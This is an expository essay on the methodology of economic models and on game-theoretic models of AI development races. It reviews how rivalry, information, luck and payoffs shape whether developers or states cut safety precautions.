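An economist can also defend an extreme result without expecting it to come true. On this view, the modeler exaggerates one force on purpose, and readers can learn something true as long as they know which one.

### Models as caricatures

Gibbard and Varian (1978), in *Economic Models*, distinguish two ways of using a model whose assumptions are false. An approximation stays as close to the facts as it can while remaining simple. A caricature deliberately distorts the facts to bring out one feature. A more accurate model can explain that feature less well, because its effect might be too small to notice if every factor had its proper weight.

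Michael Spence's model of education is one example. Employers may prefer graduates partly because people who do well at college also tend to do well at work, regardless of what they learned. To study this effect, Spence assumed, without believing it, that education adds nothing to a worker's productivity. If college had also taught useful skills in his model, graduates would have earned more for two reasons, and it would have been harder to see how much effort students were wasting just to prove their ability. A reader who took the assumption as fact might want to close the universities, but one who knew why Spence made it would conclude only that some spending on education may be wasteful.

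Gibbard and Varian disagree with Milton Friedman, who argued that economists should judge a model by the accuracy of its conclusions, however unrealistic its assumptions. They point out that economists often use models to work out what would happen in new circumstances. A model's good past record is then reassuring only if the accuracy of its conclusions is connected to the accuracy of its assumptions. No model has a record for an economy without human labor, so readers have little besides the assumptions to judge it by.

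### Credible worlds

In *Credible Worlds*, Sugden (2000) finds that Gibbard and Varian say little about how a caricature explains anything in the real world. His main example is George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market. Every car is worth 50% more to buyers than to its owner, so every car should change hands. But only the owners know how good their cars are, and quality is spread evenly from worthless upward. If the price is $1,000, only people who value their cars at $1,000 or less will sell. The average car on offer is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, who will not pay $1,000 for it. The same thing happens at every other price, so nobody sells a car.

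In reality, people sell used cars all the time. Sugden takes Akerlof to be describing, in extreme form, a tendency for bad cars to drive out good ones. That tendency can remain when the model is made less extreme. Suppose the worst car is worth $400 to its owner and the best is worth $2,000. Buyers will now pay up to $1,200, because the cars on offer at that price are worth $800 to their owners on average and $1,200 to buyers. Cars can now sell, but only the worse half of them.

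Sugden thinks people reason from a model to the world much as they reason from one real case to another. Someone who had seen racially segregated housing in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit would expect to find it in Cleveland. Thomas Schelling's model adds an imaginary city to these examples. Its residents live on a checkerboard and move if fewer than a third of their neighbors belong to their own group. The city becomes sharply segregated, although everyone would be content to be outnumbered two to one.

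For this to work, the imaginary city has to be credible in the way a realistic novel is, with events that could have happened. The model's assumptions must be consistent with one another and with what people know about causes in the real world. Sugden distrusts models in which people are perfectly rational in one situation and follow crude rules of thumb in another, since the modeler may have chosen the mixture to get a particular result.

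Schelling's readers could look at real cities and see the pattern his model produced, which gave them some reason to think he had found its cause. Nobody can check a model of full automation or a singleton this way. Such a model supports only a weaker argument, that its causes are at work in the world and so its outcome may follow. A critic can reasonably ask whether something the modeler left out would stop the process before it reached that outcome.

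### Generality, realism and precision

Any model of a complicated system must distort it somewhat. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, describes what a complete model of interacting species would require: perhaps 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measured quantities, some of which would take a lifetime each to measure. Nobody could solve the equations, and even if they could, the solution would mean nothing to them.

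Levins concludes that biologists must give up some generality, realism or precision. Many fishery biologists give up generality, studying a particular species closely enough to make accurate short-term predictions about it. Physicists who move into biology tend to give up realism. Their equations apply widely and give exact answers but leave out a great deal. Levins preferred to give up precision. He would assume only that one quantity rises with another, without choosing a formula, and settle for conclusions about which of two environments would have more of something.

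Orzack and Sober (1993) objected in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* that a modeler can sometimes improve all three at once. Levins (1993) agreed in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* that this is easy with a poor model, but argued that as a model gets better, large gains in one respect usually require losses in another.

Many formal models of advanced AI sacrifice realism. Jones's calculation of how long to run a dangerous AI could apply to any society and gives an answer in years, but it reduces the AI to a growth rate and a risk of extinction. In Levins's preferred style, the conclusion would be only that a more risk-averse society should stop sooner. That conclusion is less useful to a government that needs a date, but it holds for all three utility functions for which Jones calculated such different dates.

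### How robustness analysis works

To deal with unrealistic assumptions, Levins proposes building several models with different simplifications and seeing where they agree. As he puts it, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." This method is called robustness analysis, and *Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg 2005) divides it into four steps, using predator-prey models.

The first step is to look for a result that several models share. In the simplest model, prey multiply at a rate r when there are no predators, and predators die at a rate m when there are no prey. If predators catch prey at a rate a and turn their catch into offspring at a rate b, the average populations are

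predators = r ÷ a

prey = m ÷ (a × b)

A pesticide that kills both kinds of animal lowers r and raises m. The number of predators therefore falls and the number of prey rises, so a farmer who sprays an insect pest may end up with more of it. The model also implies that both populations will swing up and down forever. A second model adds a limit to how many prey the land can support. The endless swings disappear, but the pesticide still helps the prey, as in this example:

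| Model | Before spraying | After spraying |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on prey | 50 prey, 10 predators | 70 prey, 8 predators |
| Limit of 200 prey | 50 prey, 7.5 predators | 70 prey, 5.2 predators |

Here a and b are both 0.1, and spraying lowers r from 1 to 0.8 and raises m from 0.5 to 0.7. Weisberg finds the same effect in a third model, which limits how much each predator can eat.

The next step is to find the shared feature of the models that produces the result. In these models, the number of predators depends mostly on how fast prey multiply, and the number of prey depends mostly on how fast predators die. The third step is to claim that, other things being equal, a general pesticide will favor the prey wherever real populations depend on each other in this way. Finally, the modeler varies the conditions to find out when the claim fails.

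*Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) argues that economists do this collectively whenever they derive a familiar result from new assumptions. Its example is Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry gathers in one region. Firms want to be near a large market, and workers want to live where there are many goods to buy. If transport is cheap, firms can still serve customers elsewhere. To avoid modeling a transport industry, Krugman assumed that part of each shipment melts away on the way, like an iceberg. Later economists replaced this assumption and the formula for consumers' preferences, and industry still gathered in one region when transport was cheap enough.

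In Krugman's model, a small change in transport costs can also tip the economy abruptly from an even spread of industry to a corner solution, with all industry concentrated in one region. This abruptness proved less robust, since the change became gradual when Diego Puga allowed for congestion or for differences among firms.

### When every model makes the same mistake

Orzack and Sober have a more serious objection to robustness analysis. If modelers knew that at least one of their models was true, they could trust anything that all the models implied. But they usually know that every model is false, or don't know whether any is true. The models may then agree only because of something they have in common.

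Suppose three modelers study a race between two AI developers, who each choose a speed from 0 to 1. All three assume that the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. The risk of accidents lowers a developer's expected payoff by 20 at full speed, and by proportionally less at lower speeds. Developers with equal speeds are equally likely to win.

In the "lead" model, a developer's chance of winning rises steadily with its lead, reaching 100% if it goes at full speed while its rival stands still. In the "ratio" model, the chances are proportional to speed, so a developer twice as fast as its rival wins two times out of three. In the "copying" model, many developers race in random pairs, each choosing either full speed or zero, and the faster one always wins. Developers gradually switch to whichever choice has earned more on average.

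Developers end up at full speed in every model, even though the models differ on how speed affects winning, which speeds are available and even whether developers calculate. This looks like strong evidence. But suppose the runner-up keeps part of the market, so that the winner gets 65 and the loser gets 35.

| Model | Speed if the winner gets 100 and the loser 0 | Speed if the winner gets 65 and the loser 35 |
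|---|---|---|
| Lead | 1 | 0 |
| Ratio | 1 | 0.375 |
| Copying | 1 | 0 |

Winning is now worth only 30 more than losing. In the lead and copying models, going from zero to full speed raises a developer's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, which is worth 15 but costs 20. In the ratio model, developers speed up until the gain from a little more speed no longer exceeds its cost, which happens when 30 ÷ (4 × speed) = 20. The modelers could have kept varying their other assumptions without discovering this, because they had all assumed a single prize.

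Levins replies to Orzack and Sober that a model can be partly true. He divides each model into a core that all the models share and a part that varies. If the core leads to the same result with every plausible version of the varying part, the result follows from the core. Testing whether the core is true takes observation. The three race models therefore support the claim that a large enough single prize leads to full speed, but they provide no evidence that the real AI race has a single prize.

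Weisberg also thinks robustness analysis finds "if-then" claims but does not confirm them. Confidence in such a claim comes partly from past success in representing this kind of system with this kind of mathematics. To use the claim to make a prediction, someone still has to show that the "if" part holds and that nothing else interferes.

Kuorikoski and colleagues make a somewhat stronger case. Economists know that goods cost something to transport, and that shipments do not melt on the way, as some models assume. If they learn that the result does not depend on the melting assumption, they have good reason to trust it more. This reasoning works only if the core assumptions are realistic and the simplifications are unlikely to cause the same error. In *The epistemic value of independent lies*, Harris (2021) argues that the kind of independence this reasoning needs is not feasible.

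Kuorikoski and colleagues acknowledge that shared errors can be hard to detect. They cite the philosopher William Wimsatt, who examined models in biology that all led to the same conclusion, that selection among groups has no real effect on evolution. Wimsatt argued that this happened because the same bias was built into all of them. The same could easily happen with models of AI races, since modelers often start from one another's work. For example, Cimpeanu and colleagues built on the race model of Han and colleagues, so agreement between their results is weaker evidence than if the two models had been developed independently.

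### A test for extreme results

An extreme result is informative if it is a bound, a limit that the real outcome will not pass. That requires everything the modeler left out to push the outcome in the same direction. In the race models, if the two payoffs add up to 100 and neither is negative, the gap between winning and losing is widest with a single prize, where the winner gets all 100. A narrower gap never makes anyone go faster, so no other division of the 100 would produce a higher speed.

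The bound fails if losing can be worse than getting nothing, as it might be for a country that feared attack by the winner. If full speed cost 40 instead of 20, developers in the ratio model competing for a single prize of 100 would choose a speed of 0.625. They would go at full speed if the loser also lost 60.

An extreme result can also be informative because it shows which way a process pushes. Levins notes that a model can do this "without predicting the outcome". In all three race models, leaving more for the runner-up slows the developers down. But modelers have to check the direction too. In Levins's example, a standard equation for population growth implies that species able to multiply faster have smaller populations on average, but adding predators to the equation can reverse this result.

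Reading such a result as a forecast would be a mistake. Using the single-prize models to predict that every AI developer will go at full speed would be like using Akerlof's model to predict that used-car dealers will have nothing to sell.

It is also a mistake to rely on advice that holds only at the exact corner. All three models support leaving something for the runner-up. In the lead and copying models, giving the runner-up 35 stops the race completely, so a government might decide that it no longer needs safety inspectors. But in the ratio model, each developer still goes at 0.375 and can expect to lose 7.5 to accidents, so the government would still need them.

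The difference between a corner and a point very near it can matter just as much in models of automation. Suppose labor's share of income falls from 60% to 1% while the economy grows a hundredfold. Workers as a group would earn two-thirds more than before, but if their share fell to zero, they would earn nothing, however large the economy became. A government that rounded 1% down to zero would badly underestimate how much people could still earn from work.

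## Do rivals in a one-shot AI race abandon safety?

In a one-shot race, each developer decides once how careful to be, without seeing what the others have decided. Formal work on AI races began with a model of this kind, *Racing to the Precipice*, which Armstrong and colleagues published in 2013. Rivals in that model almost always keep some precautions, although the title suggests they will abandon them all to finish first. Later one-shot models give harsher or gentler results, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about winning, losing and disaster.

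### Capability minus safety

In the 2013 model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level between 0, which means no precautions, and 1, which means complete safety. The team with the highest score wins:

score = capability − safety

If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works as intended with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk. The number µ measures how much talent counts compared with skipping precautions. When µ is 2, the best possible team's advantage over the worst is twice the most a team can gain by dropping its precautions.

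A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, which ranges from 0 to 1. A team with no enmity does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *t*, its chance of winning rises by t ÷ µ. Winning is worth s × enmity more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains

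t × s × enmity ÷ µ

But the team already had a 1 in *n* chance of winning, and if it wins, it now runs an extra risk *t* of disaster. That costs it t ÷ n. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = µ ÷ (enmity × n)

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level equal to µ divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity. If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, each chooses 0.5.

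A team that took no precautions would cause a disaster by winning, so safety doesn't fall to zero. The less safe the teams are, the less winning is worth. Safety approaches zero only as µ approaches zero, when the teams are so evenly matched that the slightest cut in precautions decides the race. Between that corner and complete safety, the solution is interior, with teams taking some precautions but not all.

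If each team knows its own capability but not the others', the weaker teams take more risks:

safety = own capability ÷ (enmity × (n − 1) + 1)

A team with no capability at all would take no precautions, but it would also never win. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins and chooses

safety = lead over the runner-up ÷ enmity

or complete safety if that is more than 1. If the strongest team were any more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. Safety is therefore zero if the two best teams are exactly tied, which almost never happens when capabilities are random.

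The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2.

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk in this model, and teams that know nothing about capabilities are always at least as safe as teams that know something. Whether teams are safer knowing everyone's capability or only their own depends on the model's parameters. With µ = 1, two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's.

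### Adding luck

The highest score always wins in this model, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They use a contest success function, a formula that turns the rivals' scores into chances of winning:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

Here exp is the exponential function and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.5 wins 73% of the time if *m* is 2 and 98% of the time if *m* is 8. As *m* grows without limit, the formula approaches the rule that the highest score always wins.

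Luck removes the corner at an exact tie. Take two states with an enmity of 1 that know they are equally capable. A small cut *t* in one state's safety now raises its chance of winning by only m × t ÷ 4. It gains m × t × s ÷ 4 and loses t ÷ 2, so both states choose

s = 2 ÷ m

or complete safety if *m* is 2 or less. Safety is 0.5 when *m* is 4 and 0.25 when *m* is 8. It approaches zero only as luck disappears.

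Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that publicity is less risky than secrecy except in highly decisive races. States that discover they are far apart compete less, and only those that discover they are close cut their precautions sharply. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

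Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness when researchers must search a wide range of ideas, and high decisiveness when a technology improves on an existing one. By that reasoning, a race to scale up known AI methods would be more dangerous than a race to find a missing idea.

### Two states that can pause or race

Many later models replace the safety scale with a choice between holding back and racing. Suppose two states each value winning at 1 and value both losing and disaster at 0. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. A state that races alone wins, but causes a disaster with probability *d*. If both race, each has half the chance of a safe victory. One state's payoffs are then:

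| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | 0 |
| Race | 1 − d | (1 − d) ÷ 2 |

If the rival races, racing is better unless disaster is certain. If the rival pauses, racing is better only when *d* is below 0.5. In that case the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer to pause together. When *d* is above 0.5, the game is a stag hunt, and mutual pausing is also an equilibrium.

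Now suppose that losing to a rival whose AI works is worth 0.3. Two pausing states can each expect the average of 1 and 0.3, or 0.65, while a lone racer still gets 1 − d, so the boundary moves to d = 0.35. If the risk of disaster is 40%, making defeat more bearable turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, with no change in the technology. The states might still race if each expects the other to.

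Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Their successors at RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, apply it to two countries seeking artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thought in most economic and military tasks. The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A cautious country has a chance *x* of beating an accelerating one. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

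(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, so the left-hand side is 20. Both countries accelerate if *c* is 10, but the game becomes a stag hunt if *c* is 30. So despite the title, a prisoner's dilemma is only one of the model's two main outcomes.

In both outcomes, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too. This follows from the assumption that *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country adds no danger by joining in. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations. If *c* were 30 with one accelerating country and 60 with two, a country that joined in would gain 20 but lose another 30. Pausing would then be best whatever the rival did, and mutual pausing would be the only equilibrium.

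### When the rival will deploy anyway

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker result by asking what a state should do when its rival is about to deploy AGI. Suppose that deployment costs 10, that the AGI is safe with probability 0.5 and that a catastrophe would cost each state 100. The winner takes everything, and a safe AGI is worth 60. A state that deploys first can expect

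0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 − 10 = −30

A state that waits while its rival deploys has an expected payoff of −50, because it shares the risk of catastrophe and has no chance at the prize. So it deploys first, even though it expects a loss from doing so. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, both payoffs would fall by 450 and the difference between them would still be 20.

With the original numbers, deploying first is better than following whenever AGI is worth more than 20, but it has a positive expected value only when AGI is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the loss from catastrophe rises to 1,000, the region runs from 20 to 1,020. A greater danger therefore doesn't deter states from racing, and it makes more races irrational from their own point of view.

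The catastrophe cancels out because the rival will deploy anyway, and one state's restraint does not make the rival's deployment any safer. If both states could wait and receive 0, each would prefer that to −30, and mutual waiting would be an equilibrium. Tan accepts that the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, but argues that his own model applies once the race is underway. Two governments that disagree about whether the race is a trap may therefore be disagreeing about whether it is too late for both to stop.

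The catastrophe also stops canceling out if a state trusts its own AGI more than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own would be safe with probability 0.5 and its rival's with probability 0.4. Deploying first then seems to reduce the probability of catastrophe by 0.1, which is worth 10 and offsets the whole cost of deployment. The state would deploy a system of almost no value just to keep its rival from going first, and its incentive to race would grow with the severity of the catastrophe.

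Tan's remedies change the payoffs. One imposes a private liability for unsafe deployment, and another gives the loser a share of the prize. In this example, with either a liability of 200 or a share of about 45%, a state should deploy first only when AGI is worth more than 220, the value above which deployment benefits the two states taken together. Tan concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin as collateral, but a smaller liability would still raise the threshold.

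### When disaster is worse than defeat

Armstrong and colleagues never let a disaster be worse than a hated rival's success. An essay from August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, drops this restriction. Its author, who teaches philosophy, was answering the claim that fear of doom could hold back an AI race only if the chance of doom were well above 50%. In the essay's model, nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence, and a lone builder either wins or causes a disaster. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when

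chance of disaster = value of winning ÷ (value of winning + cost of disaster)

The boundary is 50% only if disaster is as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. So the result depends on how the players value disaster relative to winning. One commenter objected that a leader might value winning enormously, because superintelligence could save them from dying of old age.

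This formula does not include the value of losing, which moved the boundary from 0.5 to 0.35 in the example of the two states. In that example, a pause only postponed a contest that someone would still lose. In the essay, a pause means nobody builds superintelligence, so no one wins or loses. Better terms for the loser would therefore do more to stabilize a temporary pause than a permanent one.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also allows catastrophe to cost more than the prize is worth, and adds luck through a formula like that of Emery-Xu and colleagues. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure the paper bases on surveys of experts. Suppose two equally capable states compete for a prize that goes entirely to the winner. If luck is limited (σ = 0.1 in the paper's notation, equivalent to a decisiveness of 10), the model's formulas give these equilibria:

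| Cost of catastrophe, as a multiple of the prize | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause |

Above 8.9, a state should pause even if its rival races. It would still win 18% of the time, and each of those victories would be safe for everyone. In Tan's model, a state can't make the world safer this way. Doubling the amount of luck lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is then less likely to bring victory.

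A gap in capability can also lead the two states to make different choices. Suppose one of them would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and the loss from a catastrophe is twice the value of the prize. The leader pauses because it would still win 62% of the time against a racing rival. The laggard races because racing is its best chance of catching up.

The result in the middle row of the table depends on allowing states only two options, pausing and racing. When the states are equally capable and a catastrophe would mean a loss twice the value of the prize, a state whose rival pauses can expect a payoff of 0.5 by pausing too and 0.45 by racing, so mutual pausing is stable. But if the state could lower its safety from 1 to 0.95, a third of the way to racing, it could expect 0.53. The rival would have the same reason to make a small cut.

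If the states could choose any safety level, both would choose

safety = 0.2 × (1 + cost of catastrophe)

up to a maximum of 1. When catastrophe costs twice the prize, safety is 0.6 and the risk of catastrophe is 40%. The states would choose complete safety only if catastrophe cost at least four times the prize. More options thus replace the stag hunt with an interior solution, but one that is far more dangerous than a pause.

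Negotiators have a reason to prefer rules that are hard to break by small amounts, because states can gradually weaken a promise to take reasonable care more easily than a ban on training a certain kind of system. Even in a stag hunt, where each state prefers to cooperate if the other does, each must still trust the other. Rivals face the same problem when they choose how long to keep racing. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop.

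### The number of rivals

In the 2013 model, adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When nobody knows anyone's capability, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level, unless the teams were already choosing complete safety. Each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory riskier.

Adding teams can instead lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

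*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread across more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and both total speed and the risk of doom rise. The result depends on holding the pool fixed, which separates the effect of adding rivals from the effect of adding money and computing power. Newcomers who brought their own investors would add both rivals and resources.

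The model also has a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This is the reasoning behind Tan's suicide region, applied to firms.

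Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but it makes development safer in markets below the critical size and more dangerous in markets above it. Limits on computing power could therefore backfire in a market with few firms, because each might spend less on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can slow its rivals by credibly committing to safety.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a calibrated model to examine the number of rivals. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research and keeps to that share from when machine-learning engineering is automated until AI surpasses human scientists in every field. With three laboratories racing, that period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, it lasts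 69 months and the risk is about 4%. These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts.

Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would put exactly half of their computing power into research. Although this looks like an interior solution, the model cannot explain why they stop at half. It is useful for separating two reasons they go so fast. Each laboratory wants the commercial prize, and each counts only its own share of the losses that its speed could inflict on everyone.

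Whether more laboratories make each one race harder depends on the assumption about how danger grows with their number. If the industry's total danger at a given research share stays the same, each laboratory races harder as others join. If every newcomer adds a fixed amount of danger, each laboratory may do less research, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

In this model, racing is harmful mainly because it makes laboratories move faster. Laboratories put 5% of their computing power into safety research, and requiring all of them to put in 25% would lower the risk only from 75% to 54%. In September 2026, six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that such an agreement could lower the risk somewhat but would not slow the race, because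 each laboratory would still gain as much by going faster.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge, which would leave fewer rivals and less incentive to cut corners on safety. In Gan's model, the laboratories could instead stay separate. If they all published their capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and what they do publish reaches foreign rivals who may not publish in return.

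## Do rivals still race when they can watch each other and slow down?

Rivals who can see and respond to each other's moves sometimes end up holding back, although racing often remains possible. Fudenberg and Koh study this in their September 2026 model, where two firms can change speed at any moment.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of all its past development, and the higher of the two firms' capabilities is the frontier. Safety research and institutions raise the safety threshold, the highest capability that carries no risk, at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Once the frontier is above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, which is the rate at which disasters arrive, depends only on the frontier, so a firm that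 is behind can catch up without adding danger.

A firm's profit before any disaster is

profit = exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α (alpha) is larger than β (beta). A firm therefore gains when both advance equally, but it gains more when it advances alone. Firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. A racing firm goes at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, tied firms race up to the safety threshold and then advance along it at speed *g*. If they start slightly above it, they pause until safety research catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to draw level, and the leader plays its best response, which may be to wait for the other firm.

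### What pacing and racing are worth

Suppose the firms are tied exactly at the threshold, with α = 0.5, β = 0.3, r = 0.4 and g = 0.5, and measure time in years. If both pace, their profits grow at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 a year without risk. As a multiple of current annual profit, this is worth

pacing = 1 ÷ (r − g × (α − β)) = 1 ÷ 0.3 = 3.33

If both race, profits grow at 0.2 a year, but a disaster may end them. A constant hazard lowers their value in the same way as extra discounting:

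racing = 1 ÷ (r + hazard − (α − β)) = 1 ÷ (0.2 + hazard)

The two are equal when the hazard is 0.1. The table's last column covers strategies that depend only on current capabilities and the safety threshold.

| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.33 | 4.00 | Racing only |
| 0.15 | 3.33 | 2.86 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.30 | 3.33 | 2.00 | Pacing only |

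At a hazard of 0.05, the firms cannot sustain pacing forever. A firm that always races gets at least 4.00 whatever its rival does, because the frontier moves as it would if both raced and the rival can never get ahead.

At 0.15, both firms would be better off pacing, yet racing is still an equilibrium. The comparison of joint payoffs leaves out what a firm can achieve by slowing down alone. Take a firm at the threshold that is slightly ahead of a rival who always races. For as long as the leader paces, it avoids a hazard of 0.15 a year, but it gives up (1 − g) × α = 0.25 a year of growth in its later profits. So it races. If the rival slowed down as well, the leader would get back (1 − g) × β = 0.15, and restraint would cost it only 0.10. This gives two cutoffs:

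pacing is an equilibrium if hazard ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β) = 0.10

racing is an equilibrium if hazard ≤ (1 − g) × α = 0.25

The second cutoff depends on α itself. If α were 0.3 and β were 0.1, the joint payoffs in the table would be the same, but racing would stop being an equilibrium above 0.15.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example, using different numbers, of a leader that slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival follows the pacing strategy, both firms then stay at the threshold permanently. If the rival always races, the leader gets a short safe period, loses its lead and ends up racing anyway. Its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start.

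Firms hold back because racing is dangerous, so a policy that lowered the hazard from 0.15 to 0.05 could lead them to race instead of pacing themselves. The chance of disaster within ten years would rise from zero to 39%. The firms would accept that risk because they count only their own profits. If they also counted some of the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

Faster safety research helps more reliably. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.04 and 0.10, and pacing would be the only equilibrium at a hazard of 0.15. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as the fastest possible development.

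At a hazard of 0.15, tied firms that are already above the threshold will pause only if safety research can catch up within about eight months. If it would take longer, they keep racing, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and leave them exposed to the danger they have already created. With these numbers, once firms have raced beyond the threshold for eight months, they will no longer pause.

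### Restraint without moderate speeds

The firms still spend much of their time at a speed of 0 or 1, because their payoff is linear in speed. Restraint is possible because each firm can base today's speed on what its rival did yesterday, which one-shot models don't allow. It doesn't require the wider choice of speeds, since firms that could only race or pause could stay close to the threshold by pausing for a month and then racing for a month.

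The racing corner can even help support restraint. Suppose both firms pace until one departs from the plan, and then both race forever. This threat sustains permanent pacing if the hazard is low enough to make the threat credible and pacing is worth at least as much as racing. In the example, both conditions hold for hazards from 0.10 to 0.25.

But cooperation isn't always safe. Fudenberg and Koh find that, under some conditions, there are equilibria in which firms take turns making risky advances and both earn more than they would by pacing.

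### Hidden capabilities

A threat to race works only if the rival finds out in time. AI companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a model and deploying it. Profits and risk begin only at deployment, which is also when the rival learns what the firm has built. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.15, secretly racing against a rival that paces until it finds out is worth

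5 − 2.14 × exp(−0.2 × lag)

| Lag before the rival finds out | Value of racing in secret | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.86 | 3.33 |
| 1 year | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| 2 years | 3.56 | 3.33 |
| It never finds out | 5.00 | 3.33 |

Pacing is sustainable if the lag is less than about 15 months. With a longer lag, a firm can build such a large lead that the rival's response comes too late. At a hazard of 0.25 or more, pacing is sustainable with any lag, because the danger alone deters a firm from racing ahead.

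Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. For example, a firm could let an outside evaluator such as METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI models, follow its research from the inside.

### Why the advice on secrecy reverses

Armstrong and colleagues advised nearly the opposite. In their 2013 model, teams are safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, a result they call "the curse of too much information". They suggest encouraging teams to keep their knowledge private when capability matters a lot or enmity is high.

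The models disagree partly because a rival's capability reveals different things in each. In the 2013 model, capability is assigned at random. Learning a rival's capability tells a team how much it must cut its precautions to win, or how many it can keep and still win, but the team has no later move in which to reward a careful rival or punish a reckless one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capability is the sum of past speeds, so a firm that sees its rival's capability can tell whether the rival has kept to the agreed pace, and it still has time to respond. In the last row of the table, firms can't do this, and racing becomes much more attractive.

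The rule for winning also matters. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) point out that information is harmful in the 2013 model because teams know exactly what they must do to outdo each other, and because doing slightly more guarantees the whole prize. They doubt that this describes AI development while nobody knows which steps lead to the most powerful systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that even in a one-shot race, public information was less risky than secrecy unless small leads were highly decisive. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

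The case for openness is therefore strongest while rivals still have time to respond to what they learn. Just before the race ends, when each has one safety decision left, proof that they are nearly tied could make both more reckless.

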